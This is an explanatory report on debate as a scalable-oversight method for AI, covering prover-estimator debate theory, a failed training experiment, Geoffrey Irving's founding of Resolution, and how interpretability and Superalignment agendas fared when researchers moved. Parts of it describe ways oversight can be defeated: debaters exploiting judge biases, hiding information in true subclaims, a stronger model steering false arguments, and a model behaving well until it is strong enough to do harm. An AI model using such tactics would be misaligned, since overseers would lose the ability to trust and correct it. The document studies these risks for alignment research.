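When another reader asked for an example of a claim with no stable argument, Barnes pointed to proofs in which every step must be correct. She was discussing the first version, which seemed to exclude any argument whose errors could accumulate. The corrected version is less strict, since a proof with five necessary steps has $\rho=5$. But Alice's guaranteed reward shrinks as $\rho$ grows, so she may still earn too little from a long proof to affect training.

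Pfau thought the practical value of debate depends on how hard it is to make models more reliable on loosely defined questions. Models already seem to apply to these questions some of what they learn on questions with checkable answers. He proposed a test in which the debaters can see a textbook proof of theorem X, the judge can't, and they debate whether the proof uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater could offer a different, correct proof, so the honest debater has to argue about which proof would be natural or clear. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in this case.

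Irving agreed with Barnes that the next step was more experiments. He thought those run since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem, and he wanted new datasets designed to expose it. Barnes favoured well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. She wanted to know whether they reach the right answer very reliably, because testing only for a statistically significant gain over a baseline requires many cheap, shallow examples.

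### What the debaters know and what the judge gets wrong

The proof assumes that Alice and Bob can draw on the same knowledge. A reader asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving answered that they should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob could also see Alice's reasoning or context. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may be able to steer a false argument in ways Bob can't counter. This rules out supervising a strong new model with only an older, weaker one as its opponent.

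Irving also explained why honest Alice has to know the answer to every subclaim. Without that condition, a theorist could rewrite a problem as algebra over finite fields, where there is always plenty of independent evidence. The argument would be formally stable but made up of questions the model doesn't know how to answer. This is closely related to Irving's older demand that proofs *relativise*, or hold even when human judgement is a black box. He returned to that demand with Simon Marshall at AISI, and prover-estimator debate meets it by asking the judge only about the claims at the end.

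A human judge treated as a black box can still give wrong answers. Charlie Steiner, a reader, asked what would happen if people tended to believe claims with a positive tone and disbelieve those with a negative one. Alice, the prover, writes the subclaims and chooses among them, so she could word them to make the judge's verdicts contradict each other. Bob, the estimator, would then lose either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent.

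Irving replied by separating two questions. The first is whether the answer would be safe despite human errors if people judged every branch of the argument, as in the imaginary procedure from AISI's safety case. The second is whether training with debate gives the same answer more efficiently. If the judges are biased, the procedure fails the first test, however good the debate is. Irving worried particularly about companies that plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes. AISI's team had proposed a way to tolerate some errors by reporting uncertainty, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include one.

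The protocol also leaves Alice a lot of freedom to choose her subclaims. A true conclusion may have many stable arguments, and an honest Alice needs only one. She could use that freedom to hide information in the subclaims, even if each is true. Pfau and Irving's *unexploitable search* was meant to prevent this, and the revised paper lists the danger among the problems future protocols should address.

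### Training models on the protocol

The paper recommends training Alice to propose and support a solution, and Bob to look for flaws and judge how plausible the evidence is. Developers could get Bob's probabilities from the model's output probabilities or by asking it the same question several times. The paper also recommends updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she learns from debates against a strong opponent. DeepMind's 2026 training experiment on maths problems used similarly unequal roles, but Bob wrote critiques instead of estimating the probabilities of subclaims.

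Guan and Hou (2026), of Harvard University, tried to train models on the protocol itself in *When Debate Fails*. They presented the results at a summer symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They used QuALITY, the reading-comprehension questions that NYU had used for its debates. Alice split the claim that an answer was correct into subclaims, Bob rated them, and the debate continued until a claim was simple enough to check. Larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, took the judge's place and settled these final claims by majority vote.

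Both debaters started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. Bob trained after every batch of debates to bring his probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts. Alice trained after every fifth batch, and her reward was meant to encourage both correct answers and subclaims that Bob rated badly.

Neither debater clearly learned. Bob's accuracy hovered around 60%, and the error in his probabilities kept fluctuating. Alice's average reward stayed mostly negative. Her behaviour barely changed from the original model's, and Guan and Hou thought an untrained Alice would probably have done about as well. They saw similar fluctuations with models of three and eight billion parameters. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training.

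In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the models fell far short of what the theory assumes. Alice's first subclaim did not represent the original claim well, and the next had little to do with the first. Bob's estimates stayed near 50% even though he could read the story. With subclaims this poor, the judge's final verdict is weak evidence about the original answer, so neither side gets a useful reward.

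Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn through ordinary training. They describe the problem as structural, not just a matter of scale, but their evidence doesn't establish that. They also list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among the likely causes, and these could explain why Alice hardly changed. Their Bob learned from the judge's verdicts rather than by playing to beat Alice, so the experiment did not reproduce the contest the theorem describes.

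They did not build a set of arguments with hidden flaws, because their models failed before obfuscation became relevant. They suggest getting reliable verdicts first, then coherent subclaims and well-calibrated estimates, and only then testing obfuscation. The experiment therefore suggests that the protocol is difficult to train, but it gives no evidence on whether a well-trained Bob would resist obfuscated arguments.

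Stronger models may still struggle with long debates. In his June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that models lose accuracy after a few turns. In prover-estimator debate the stakes rise with every round, so the largest rewards would depend on the turns in which the models are least accurate.

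## What happened when Irving left government with part of his team?

Irving left AISI in 2026 to start a nonprofit, Resolution, with two cofounders from AISI's Alignment Team. Other researchers from the team joined them. Resolution soon had more money than any earlier organisation working on debate had publicly committed to that research, but it plans to spend the money on many approaches besides debate. AISI kept Irving as an adviser and has not publicly named a new chief scientist.

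### From London to Berkeley

In May 2026 Irving announced that he would soon leave AISI. In *Reflections on AISI* he said he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, and he later told 80,000 Hours that living in the US was better for his partner. He called AISI his favourite job so far and had mixed feelings about leaving.

Irving left London for family reasons, but he started a nonprofit rather than joining one of the AI companies headquartered in the Bay Area because he had changed his mind about how much safety research requires a company's resources. When he left DeepMind, he thought he was setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy, because most of the research he wanted to do seemed to need a company's models and computing power. He now called that view "a bad take". Some research does need those things, but he thought people inside companies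 easily come to see it as the only research that matters.

His work at AISI had also broadened. At first he spent about 80% of his technical advising on safety cases. By the end he spent about 20% on alignment and divided the rest among most of AISI's research teams. Debate was only part of the alignment work, so it took up at most about a fifth of his advising.

The new organisation launched in June under the name Sequent. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, reported the launch on 15 June in his newsletter, *Import AI 461* (2026). Two weeks after the launch, the founders changed the name to Resolution because a friend and former colleague had started a software-verification company called Sequent about a month before them. Resolution is also a method for generating proofs in logic.

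### Who came along

Resolution's launch announcement lists seven founders. Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts came from AISI. The other four, Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi, came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies *singular learning theory* to alignment. Many settings of a model's parameters can produce the same behaviour, and this branch of mathematics studies how that affects what the model learns. Murfet had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on it.

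Pfau had helped write the debate safety case and had presented the Alignment Team's plan for outside research. According to *Alex Holness-Tofts*, a short biography from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Holness-Tofts led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, AISI's fund for outside researchers. AISI lost Irving, its chief scientist, one of its debate researchers and an organiser of its largest alignment fund to the same new employer.

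When Irving moved to DeepMind and then to AISI, he joined existing organisations and found new collaborators there. Resolution's founders instead built the organisation around the people they already worked with, and they cited the collaboration between AISI's team and Timaeus as one of their main reasons for joining forces.

Only part of AISI's team left with Irving. Benjamin Hilton and Marie Davidsen Buhl, who wrote the 2025 safety case with Irving and Pfau, are not among the founders, and the announcement doesn't name the other AISI researchers who joined. Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, Irving's co-authors on both main theoretical protocols since 2023, had never worked at AISI. The people who moved had worked together on debate for little more than a year.

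### A $160 million grant

The founders initially hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. Within about two months they had $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which had helped pay for NYU's debate experiments. It took six weeks to go from the first conversation to confirmation. Resolution receives a base of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs.

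The grant is very large for alignment research outside companies. The founders valued the whole Alignment Project at £30 million, or about $40 million. Resolution has not said how many years its grant must last or how much of it will go to debate.

Resolution will have only one funder at first, so all of its research areas, including debate, are exposed to a change of mind at that foundation. The conditional $52 million also gives Resolution a reason to recruit quickly. At launch, it planned to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff after two years. By early August it was approaching 30, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, which carried its advertisement for a chief operating officer. It had merged with Timaeus by then, so many of the 30 were probably not new to alignment research. Resolution's *Operations Staff*, another job advertisement, describes an organisation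 growing to more than 60 people in six months.

### Where debate fits

At its launch, Resolution listed five areas it might work on:

| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Debate, amplification, and "scientist AI", which aims to explain the world without pursuing goals of its own |
| Learning theory | Singular learning theory and other mathematics of how networks learn |
| Heuristic arguments | Working out what a model knows, and estimating the chance of very rare behaviour |
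| Game theory | Design of incentives, and *agent foundations*, the theory of what minds and goals are |
| Personas | How a model's character traits vary together |

Debate is one of three methods in the first area. By the end of June, when Irving spoke to 80,000 Hours, the list included philosophy, and complexity theory had become a separate area. The theory of debate draws heavily on complexity theory, so debate may get more attention than its place in the list suggests.

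Resolution has kept AISI's aim of asymptotic guarantees, and the founders gave training by debate as their example. They do not expect to prove such a guarantee for real neural networks, so they will make simplifying assumptions about training, prove what they can, and then try to bring actual training closer to those assumptions.

They also acknowledged that a method like debate is "useless" if its safe equilibria "cannot be reached by practical training", a weakness debate can't fix by itself. The first claim a developer had to support in the 2025 safety case was that training could reach them, and the Harvard experiment with prover-estimator debate failed on this point. Resolution hopes that learning theory will help by predicting which equilibria training reaches.

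Learning theory may in turn need debate. The founders compare learning theory to finding the knobs that control a model's behaviour during training. Someone still has to decide how to set those knobs, which will be hard when people can no longer judge the model's work. Scalable oversight methods such as debate could provide those judgements, but whether they do depends on which shortcuts the models have learned.

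Irving told 80,000 Hours that he would like a simple mathematical model of an AI system that has limited time to think but a large stock of learned shortcuts. Theorists could then test whether each oversight protocol works for such a system. He said none of the methods in use today could pass such a test.

When asked which alignment technique would eventually work, Irving named a combination of personas, learning dynamics and scalable oversight. Work on personas starts from the discovery that a model's traits are linked. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user also began to praise dictators. Irving thinks similar links could make good behaviour spread too. He gave this kind of structure much less thought at OpenAI, so his view of what debate must be combined with has changed since 2018.

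### Research directors and the new teams

Resolution's areas are meant to run somewhat like separate small organisations. A handful of research directors will report to Irving but have substantial autonomy over what their teams study, whom they hire and how they work. The founders said the final list of areas would depend on which directors joined. Debate's share of the work will therefore depend partly on those directors, even though Irving, who invented debate, runs the research.

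The first team announced this way works on agent foundations. Its members, according to Jeremy Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, are Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They will continue a line of research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studied the theory of intelligent agents. Their first projects are on concepts, trust, and the foundations of game theory.

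Gillen wrote that joining Resolution was not a "moral or technical endorsement" of its other projects. He thinks that most AI safety work, including his team's, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that delaying it generally matters more than technical research. He had also worried that automating alignment research might speed up AI itself, though his best guess was that Resolution would avoid work of that kind.

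In September, Resolution was also recruiting for a separate philosophy programme, according to a copy of its advertisement *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*. Its more general advertisement, *Research Scientist*, lists scalable oversight, the field that includes debate, along with learning theory and complexity theory. Resolution doesn't appear to have announced a debate team or a director for one.

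Irving also told 80,000 Hours that Resolution would not put everything into its most promising area, even if superintelligence seemed very close. He would keep funding other areas because each extra dollar of computing tends to bring less progress than the one before, and because he didn't want researchers to fear suddenly losing their jobs if another area succeeded. This policy gives debate some protection if its results are slow, and makes it unlikely that Resolution will become mainly a debate organisation even if its results are good.

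### Automating the theory

The Alignment Project tried to bring more people into alignment research, while Resolution is relying more on AI to do the work. Its founders think AI systems can now do enough mathematics and run enough experiments to speed up the research, and they expect theory to benefit most because computers can check proofs. They plan to start with modest tools, such as programs that let one model check its work against a model from another family. They then plan for people and models to build up results together, using proofs and experiments to filter out false progress.

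Debate theory looks well suited to this, since much of its recent progress consists of theorems. But the founders suggest that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and the first definition of stability in prover-estimator debate did need correcting. A proof checker can catch a false theorem but not a definition of stability that fails to describe the arguments people and AI systems really use.

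Irving co-wrote a paper on this difficulty, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. He told 80,000 Hours that a mistake in research on making AI more capable usually produces a weak model, which the developer notices and fixes, while a mistake in alignment research may produce a capable model that behaves well until it is strong enough to do serious harm. Even if the two mistakes were equally common, developers could reliably try again only after the first kind. Resolution's founders say they are not confident that automation will work in time.

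### Reasons for staying independent

The founders considered joining an AI company, which would have given them access to the newest models, good security and a view of how the models are trained. They gave two main reasons for staying outside. The first is that they can speak more loudly from outside if their research finds only obstacles to alignment. The second is that they believe safety research at companies has narrowed to a few approaches, nearly all experimental, and that newcomers who want to try something else get drawn into urgent work on current models.

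Irving later qualified the first reason. He told 80,000 Hours that the launch announcement had made warning the public sound like a last resort. He wanted Resolution to publish obstacles all the time and celebrate them as much as successes, the way complexity theorists celebrate their best-known proofs that a method can't work. Obfuscated arguments are one such obstacle.

The second reason goes back to a disagreement at OpenAI. In 2018 or 2019, Irving recalled, Dario Amodei argued that a model trained on enough good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. Irving was less sure, and he later had an example from DeepMind. The Sparrow team had trained its chatbot to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions, but when they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

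Independence could make debate harder to test. DeepMind has its own large models to train, whereas Resolution plans small and medium-sized experiments and no large training runs. Irving wants to design small experiments that each reproduce one expected obstacle. This may work for obfuscated arguments, but perhaps not with models as small as those in the Harvard experiment. The founders hope that good security will persuade companies to share their strongest models.

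The founders also acknowledged that they may worsen the shortage of experienced alignment researchers who can found or lead teams, because they are recruiting the same people as everyone else. Resolution pays well above the usual rates at nonprofits and universities, though it can't match the shares that AI companies offer. The founders hope to offset some of the harm by publishing quickly, sharing their tools where security allows, and passing some of their grant on to researchers elsewhere.

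At launch they also did not plan to hire people who still needed much mentoring, and they worried that this would leave fewer openings for newcomers. That has already changed somewhat because the research directors have autonomy, and Gillen's team intends to take on interns and junior researchers later.

### What remains at AISI

Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Irving urged safety researchers to leave companies for governments or nonprofits. He said individual researchers often overestimate how much their agenda depends on them, and that a company would probably "pick up the slack" if one left. The same reasoning applies to his own departure from AISI, except that several people who could have continued his work also left.

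It is not publicly clear who leads AISI's alignment research now. In June 2025, AISI's job advertisement *Research Manager Alignment* named Irving as the leader of the team's research. In his farewell essay, Irving invited experienced candidates to "come and do my job", so AISI had probably not chosen a successor when he wrote it. He has said that AISI finds it much easier to hire talented junior researchers than senior ones.

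AISI has since changed its leadership, but no new chief scientist appears to have been announced by early October 2026. In August, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set up the institute, was its new director and Nate Burnikell its chief strategy officer. De Zoete replaced the interim director, Adam Beaumont, who was returning to GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. On 23 September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced Leung's appointment.

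At least one other person at AISI was working on debate in Irving's last months there. At a workshop held by mid-May, Konstantinos Voudouris of AISI presented evidence that debate can backfire when debaters exploit systematic biases in the judge, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of the talks. This is one of the weak points in the 2025 safety case, so AISI had begun testing its own argument. But this work predates the departures, and AISI does not seem to have published debate research since then without Irving's group.

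When Reed asked what AISI should do in the years before superintelligence, Irving suggested tests of dangerous capabilities, stronger safeguards against misuse and loss of control, and policy advice, none of which requires a debate programme.

The Alignment Project's existing grants don't depend on Irving's presence, and some run for two years. New money is less certain, because by August UK AISI no longer expected to hold the promised second round in 2026. Holness-Tofts had left by then, which may have contributed. But the government had also abolished the department AISI belonged to, and the institute was changing directors. Either of these could have delayed a new round even if the whole team had stayed.

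## What happened to alignment agendas that moved with a team?

Resolution opened in June 2026, too recently to tell how moving with colleagues affects a research agenda. There were two earlier moves, both from OpenAI to Anthropic, though neither involved a whole team. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, moved around the time Anthropic was founded and grew well beyond its original size. The Superalignment team broke up in May 2024, and within two weeks one of its two leaders said he would continue its mission at Anthropic.

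### The Circuits project at OpenAI

Chris Olah led Clarity, one of OpenAI's four safety subteams in 2019. Its main project, Circuits, tried to reverse engineer a neural network, much as a programmer might recover source code from a finished program. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides for a 2020 talk, Olah divided the task into two steps. Researchers first work out what each neuron responds to, then study the weights, the numbers that determine how strongly neurons affect one another.

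First, the team looked at the photographs that activated a neuron and generated images that activated it as strongly as possible. One neuron fired for pictures of dogs, but it might have been detecting only snouts or fur. The generated image combined a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the arrangement of a dog's head, which supported the simpler description that the neuron detected dogs.

The team concentrated on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with about 10,000 neurons, and by 2020 thought it understood about 3,000 of them quite well. To test its explanations, the team removed a detector for heads and necks facing right, and the network then misclassified animals facing that way. In another test, the team used a short program to set the weights of hundreds of neurons by hand and build a working curve detector.

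Two of the open questions Olah listed mattered later. One was how to overcome the obstacle of *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The other was how to apply such slow, detailed work to very large models.

The Circuits project was open to people outside OpenAI from the start. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that introduced it, invited readers to collaborate. The project's chat channel soon had more than 300 members, about ten of them researchers working on circuits at various institutions. The team had also released its software, so other people could have continued some of the work even if nobody had left OpenAI.

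### Who went to Anthropic

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020. Contrary Research, which publishes company reports for investors, counts 14 other researchers who eventually followed him to Anthropic. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes a *Financial Times* report in which two people familiar with the split linked it to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. That explains why the group left, but Olah may have had his own reasons.

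Far fewer people moved from Clarity. *Zoom In* had six authors, all of whom worked at OpenAI in March 2020. The main sources for their later affiliations are *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) and Anthropic's first interpretability paper, published in December 2021.

| Author of *Zoom In* | Affiliation in March 2021 | Author of Anthropic's first paper |
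|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | None given | Yes, as project leader |
| Nick Cammarata | OpenAI | No |
| Ludwig Schubert | None given | No |
| Gabriel Goh | OpenAI | No |
| Michael Petrov | OpenAI | No |
| Shan Carter | Observable | No |

Only Olah is known to have been at Anthropic in its first year. Carter had left OpenAI by the time of Olah's 2020 talk, and he was on Anthropic's interpretability team by April 2024. Schubert's affiliation is blank, so it doesn't show where he was working. The 2021 affiliations come from a repost of Goh and colleagues' paper, so they are less certain than the authorship of the Anthropic paper.

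Interpretability is not an entirely clear example of an agenda that moved with its team. Olah left OpenAI with many colleagues, but nearly all of them came from other teams, so he had to build a new interpretability group. Irving likewise had to find new collaborators after each of his first two moves.

The old group kept publishing for some months. ML Anthology, a bibliography, lists at least six articles from 2021 that Olah wrote with Clarity colleagues for *Distill*, an online journal. Goh led one of them, *Multimodal Neurons*, and found neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and text, that respond to a concept such as Spider-Man in several forms. Chelsea Voss, also at OpenAI, confirmed that written words in a picture could make the model misidentify the picture. Olah mentored each member of the team, so its work still depended partly on him, but researchers who stayed could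 lead a major project.

The last articles of the series appeared around April 2021. *Branch Specialization* (5 April 2021) examined larger structures within a network rather than individual neurons. *Distill* later went on hiatus, and Olah's new group set up its own website in the same format.

### A new subject at Anthropic

Anthropic's first continuation of the circuits work was *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). It was published on 22 December, about a year after Amodei left OpenAI and eight and a half months after *Branch Specialization*. The paper has 25 authors, and its acknowledgements include Goh, Cammarata and Voss, as well as Irving, Christiano and Barnes from the debate work.

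The aim was the same as before, but Elhage and colleagues studied transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. They started with models of at most two layers (GPT-3 has 96) and left out the parts that contain ordinary neurons. This left the *attention heads*, which move information from one word to another.

One result was the discovery of *induction heads*, which help a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the same text. If "Obama" followed "Barack" earlier, an induction head can find that passage when "Barack" appears again and make "Obama" more likely. This requires a head in the first layer that records which word came before each position and a head in the second that uses those records to find the right place. Other researchers later reproduced the general results.

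Part of Clarity's method did not carry over when its agenda left OpenAI, so the work did not simply resume where it had stopped. The team had spent years learning to interpret neurons in image models, but Elhage and colleagues found neurons in language models much harder to understand. They called their lack of progress on the layers containing these neurons a major weakness of their paper.

The colleagues from other OpenAI teams were useful because they could build and run language models. Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3, led Anthropic's model training with Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. Most of the company's technical staff contributed to the training system. Others ran the computing cluster. Nelson Elhage built Garcon, a tool that let researchers access the internal activity of models of any size. According to Matuschak's notes, Anthropic announced in May 2021 that it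 had raised $124 million.

The later work needed such resources, but the first paper's toy models hardly did, though experiments on larger models had informed its ideas. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah explained why he thought it necessary to work with the largest models. A host that trained such models therefore mattered more to his agenda than to the theory of debate, much of which researchers can develop without them.

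### Progress on an old problem

Anthropic's group spent years studying the polysemantic neurons from Olah's 2020 list, and documented the main steps on its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website that replaced *Distill*. In September 2022 the group published toy models in which it could fully explain how such neurons arise. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons, which is called *superposition*.

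In October 2023 the group used a *sparse autoencoder* to separate the concepts in a small language model. This is an extra network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of many possible *features*, only a few of which are active at once. If $x$ is the original activity, $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction and $a_i$ the strength of feature $i$, training minimises the average of

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i.$$

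The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalises the use of many features, and a larger $\lambda$ makes that penalty stronger. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) give results for a one-layer model with 131,072 possible features. With $\lambda=5$, about 39 features were active at a time, and the reconstruction preserved about 96% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. Doubling $\lambda$ reduced the number of active features to about 20 and the share preserved to 91%, so the shorter explanation left out more of what the model does.

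The group next found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. In March 2025, five years after *Zoom In*, it published a method for connecting features into circuits. It used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, also a commercial model, to study how the model plans and reasons in several steps. It also examined whether the model's written reasoning matches what happens inside it.

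By April 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team had 17 members, ten of them hired during 2023. Anthropic estimated that the whole field had perhaps 50 full-time posts, which would put about a third of them in its own team. Olah's 2020 slides name only four Clarity colleagues, so most of the team cannot have come from Clarity, and the agenda's survival no longer depended on who had moved in 2021.

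Anthropic's leadership also supported the agenda. In an essay on interpretability, Amodei described Olah as one of the first to attempt a truly systematic research programme on the inner workings of neural networks. Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, a job advertisement, describes the field as one of the company's "core research bets" on safety and lists a base salary of $340,000 to $425,000.

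The same advertisement lists earlier research by Anthropic's staff that the company continues, including circuits, multimodal neurons, scaling laws and learning from human preferences. The list omits debate, although Amodei co-wrote the 2018 paper. It gives only examples, and Anthropic did have researchers working on debate in 2023. Still, the omission suggests that a company led by one of an agenda's authors won't necessarily make that agenda central to its work.

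Anthropic's interpretability group was still publishing in 2026. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of the group's papers, includes an April study that found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they influence its outputs. In May the group described training Claude to translate its internal state into ordinary language, and in June it published *Circuits Updates* (2026).

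Since 2024, the work has gone beyond toy models to systems that people use, which makes it relevant to assessing them. For example, if a model's written reasoning doesn't match its internal computation, a reviewer should trust what it writes less. But these papers are mainly evidence that researchers study released models, and give less evidence that anyone requires a model to pass a test before release.

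### Interpretability at OpenAI after Olah

Most of the Circuits authors stayed at OpenAI for at least a few months after Olah left, and OpenAI kept the models they had studied. The methods were already public, which probably made the move easier, because Olah's new group could build on the old results without an agreement to share them.

A later OpenAI team returned to circuits, this time in language models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes how the team trained new models in which most connections have no effect. With fewer connections, researchers can trace a behaviour through individual neurons, and some of the resulting circuits are simple enough to draw on a whiteboard. Anthropic's group, by contrast, had mostly left the model as it was and trained an autoencoder to untangle its activity.

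OpenAI's sparse models are extremely expensive to train and run, and the team thinks developers are unlikely ever to train their most advanced models directly this way. The work shows that OpenAI could again do original research on circuits after Olah left. But the later team used a different method on a different kind of network, so the work isn't evidence of an unbroken programme.

### The end of the Superalignment team

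OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind before joining OpenAI. Inc. Arabia's *OpenAI Dissolves Superalignment Team* describes the team's goal as building, within four years, an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human. OpenAI planned to give the project a significant part of its computing power.

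Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, after the departure of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired over a leak (Fortune, 2024). On 17 May, Fortune, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its wider research. The project was planned to last four years and had run for about ten months.

Leike gave his reasons publicly. According to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place for this research. He wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities, that his team had struggled to get resources, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This is one side of a dispute, but the cause of his move is clearer than the cause of Olah's.

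By the end of May, Leike had joined Anthropic. Fortune quoted his announcement that he would "continue the superalignment mission" with a new team. He named scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research as its subjects. It is unclear from the announcement how many of his OpenAI colleagues would be on the team. Sutskever, the other superalignment leader, did not go with him, so the leadership split, as iterated amplification's had when Christiano and Amodei left OpenAI for different organisations.

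John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, announced a move to Anthropic in August 2024. He left in February 2025 for Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company. Counting arrivals can overstate how many people an agenda keeps, because people may leave within months, as Schulman did.

Anthropic had also changed by the time Leike joined. The company was still being built when Olah joined in 2021, whereas Leike joined an organisation with its own large models and people already working on scalable oversight, including debate. According to Contrary Research, Amodei said in November 2024 that its staff had grown from about 300 to 950 in less than a year.

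This makes Leike's influence hard to date from publications. *A Mathematical Framework* marks a clear restart because Anthropic had no earlier interpretability papers. An Anthropic paper on scalable oversight published after May 2024 might continue Leike's work at OpenAI or a programme that Anthropic would have pursued without him.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

*Weak-to-strong generalisation* is the most distinctive part of the agenda Leike took with him. Researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one and test whether the strong model can outperform the weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. Debate addresses the same problem by helping the supervisor judge better, whereas weak-to-strong training uses flawed supervision and relies on what the stronger model has already learned.

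Suppose a weak model labels sentences from reviews as positive or not, and gets one in five wrong. If its mistakes are scattered, a strong model trained on those labels may learn what makes a review positive more easily than it memorises the errors. If the weak model always misreads sarcasm, the strong model may learn that mistake as part of the task. Biases that judges share pose the same problem for debate.

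The team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* in December 2023, five months before the breakup, so the method was public before Leike moved and researchers anywhere could take it up.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) develops a theory of when the method should work. For problems where the models predict quantities, it proves that under certain assumptions

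$$\text{strong model's error}\;\le\;\text{weak model's error}-\text{disagreement between them}.$$

If the weak model's error is 0.30 and the two models disagree by 0.10 on the same scale, the strong model's error is at most 0.20. A strong model that copies the weak model exactly gains nothing. This bound depends heavily on its assumptions, because in general a strong model can also disagree with the weak model by making new mistakes.

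The paper finds that in classification problems, the weak teacher limits what the strong model can achieve. The teacher has to perform well on new examples, and its confidence has to match how often it is right. The strong model also shouldn't train for too long, or it will start to fit the teacher's errors. Experiments with language models and smaller networks supported the theory.

The advice to stop training early is hard to follow without the right answers, which a developer supervising a superhuman system will lack. This is also why DeepMind's researchers valued the stability of debate training. Debate could improve the labels that weak-to-strong training uses. Leike's new team had both methods in its remit.

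### The agenda that OpenAI kept

OpenAI lost the two people who had led Superalignment but kept some of the work. It published its critic models in June 2024, a month after the team broke up, and the prover-verifier game the same year. Research on this scale usually takes months, so the work on critics probably depended more on decisions made before May than after. Its publication is better evidence that OpenAI finished existing projects than that it kept the whole agenda.

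Superalignment had combined scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated research into one plan with a deadline and a claim on computing power, which individual papers can't replace. After OpenAI dissolved the team, researchers in other teams could continue work on any of these subjects, but they no longer had two senior leaders whose main task was to deliver the plan.

OpenAI created a mission alignment team in September 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes its task as promoting the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Joshua Achiam led the team, which had seven employees when OpenAI disbanded it and moved them elsewhere. Its work differed from Superalignment's technical programme, so its creation doesn't show that OpenAI had restored that programme.

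Automated alignment research has since spread beyond Anthropic and OpenAI to Resolution, which has no connection to Superalignment's breakup. The first two have the advantage of building the models that would do this work, but all three face the risk Irving described, of mistakes that look like progress.

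## Does an agenda last better with one researcher or with a team?

The moves so far don't show that an agenda lasts better with a team than with one researcher. Work on debate theory continued through two moves that Irving made alone. Interpretability grew most at Anthropic, though Olah is the only one of the main Circuits authors known to have been there in its first year. The kind of work and the new host affected what each researcher could continue more than the number of colleagues who came along.

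The table compares five moves. The last two rows show how long it took after each move to publish the first paper continuing the agenda and to form a working group at the new host.

| | Debate to DeepMind | Debate to AISI | Debate to Resolution | Interpretability to Anthropic | Superalignment to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who moved | Irving | Irving | Irving and part of AISI's team | Olah, with colleagues from other teams | Leike; others unclear |
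| Publications | One theory paper on debate, several on related methods | Agenda, safety case, new protocol | A corrected version of the 2025 protocol | A series from 2021 to 2026 | Hard to separate from Anthropic's own |
| Staff | Two co-authors on theory; a team on related methods | At least four colleagues | No debate team announced | 17 by April 2024 | A new team of unknown size |
| Funding | Company budget | Salaries and an unknown share of £27 million | Unknown share of $160 million | Company budget | Company budget |
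| Progress on known problems | Honest debaters no longer need unlimited computing | Partial answer to obfuscated arguments | Too early | Methods for separating mixed concepts and tracing circuits | Hard to attribute |
| Use in practice | None reported | None reported | None reported | Studies of released models | Hard to attribute |
| Time to first paper | About four years | 13 months | No new paper known after four months | About a year | Hard to date |
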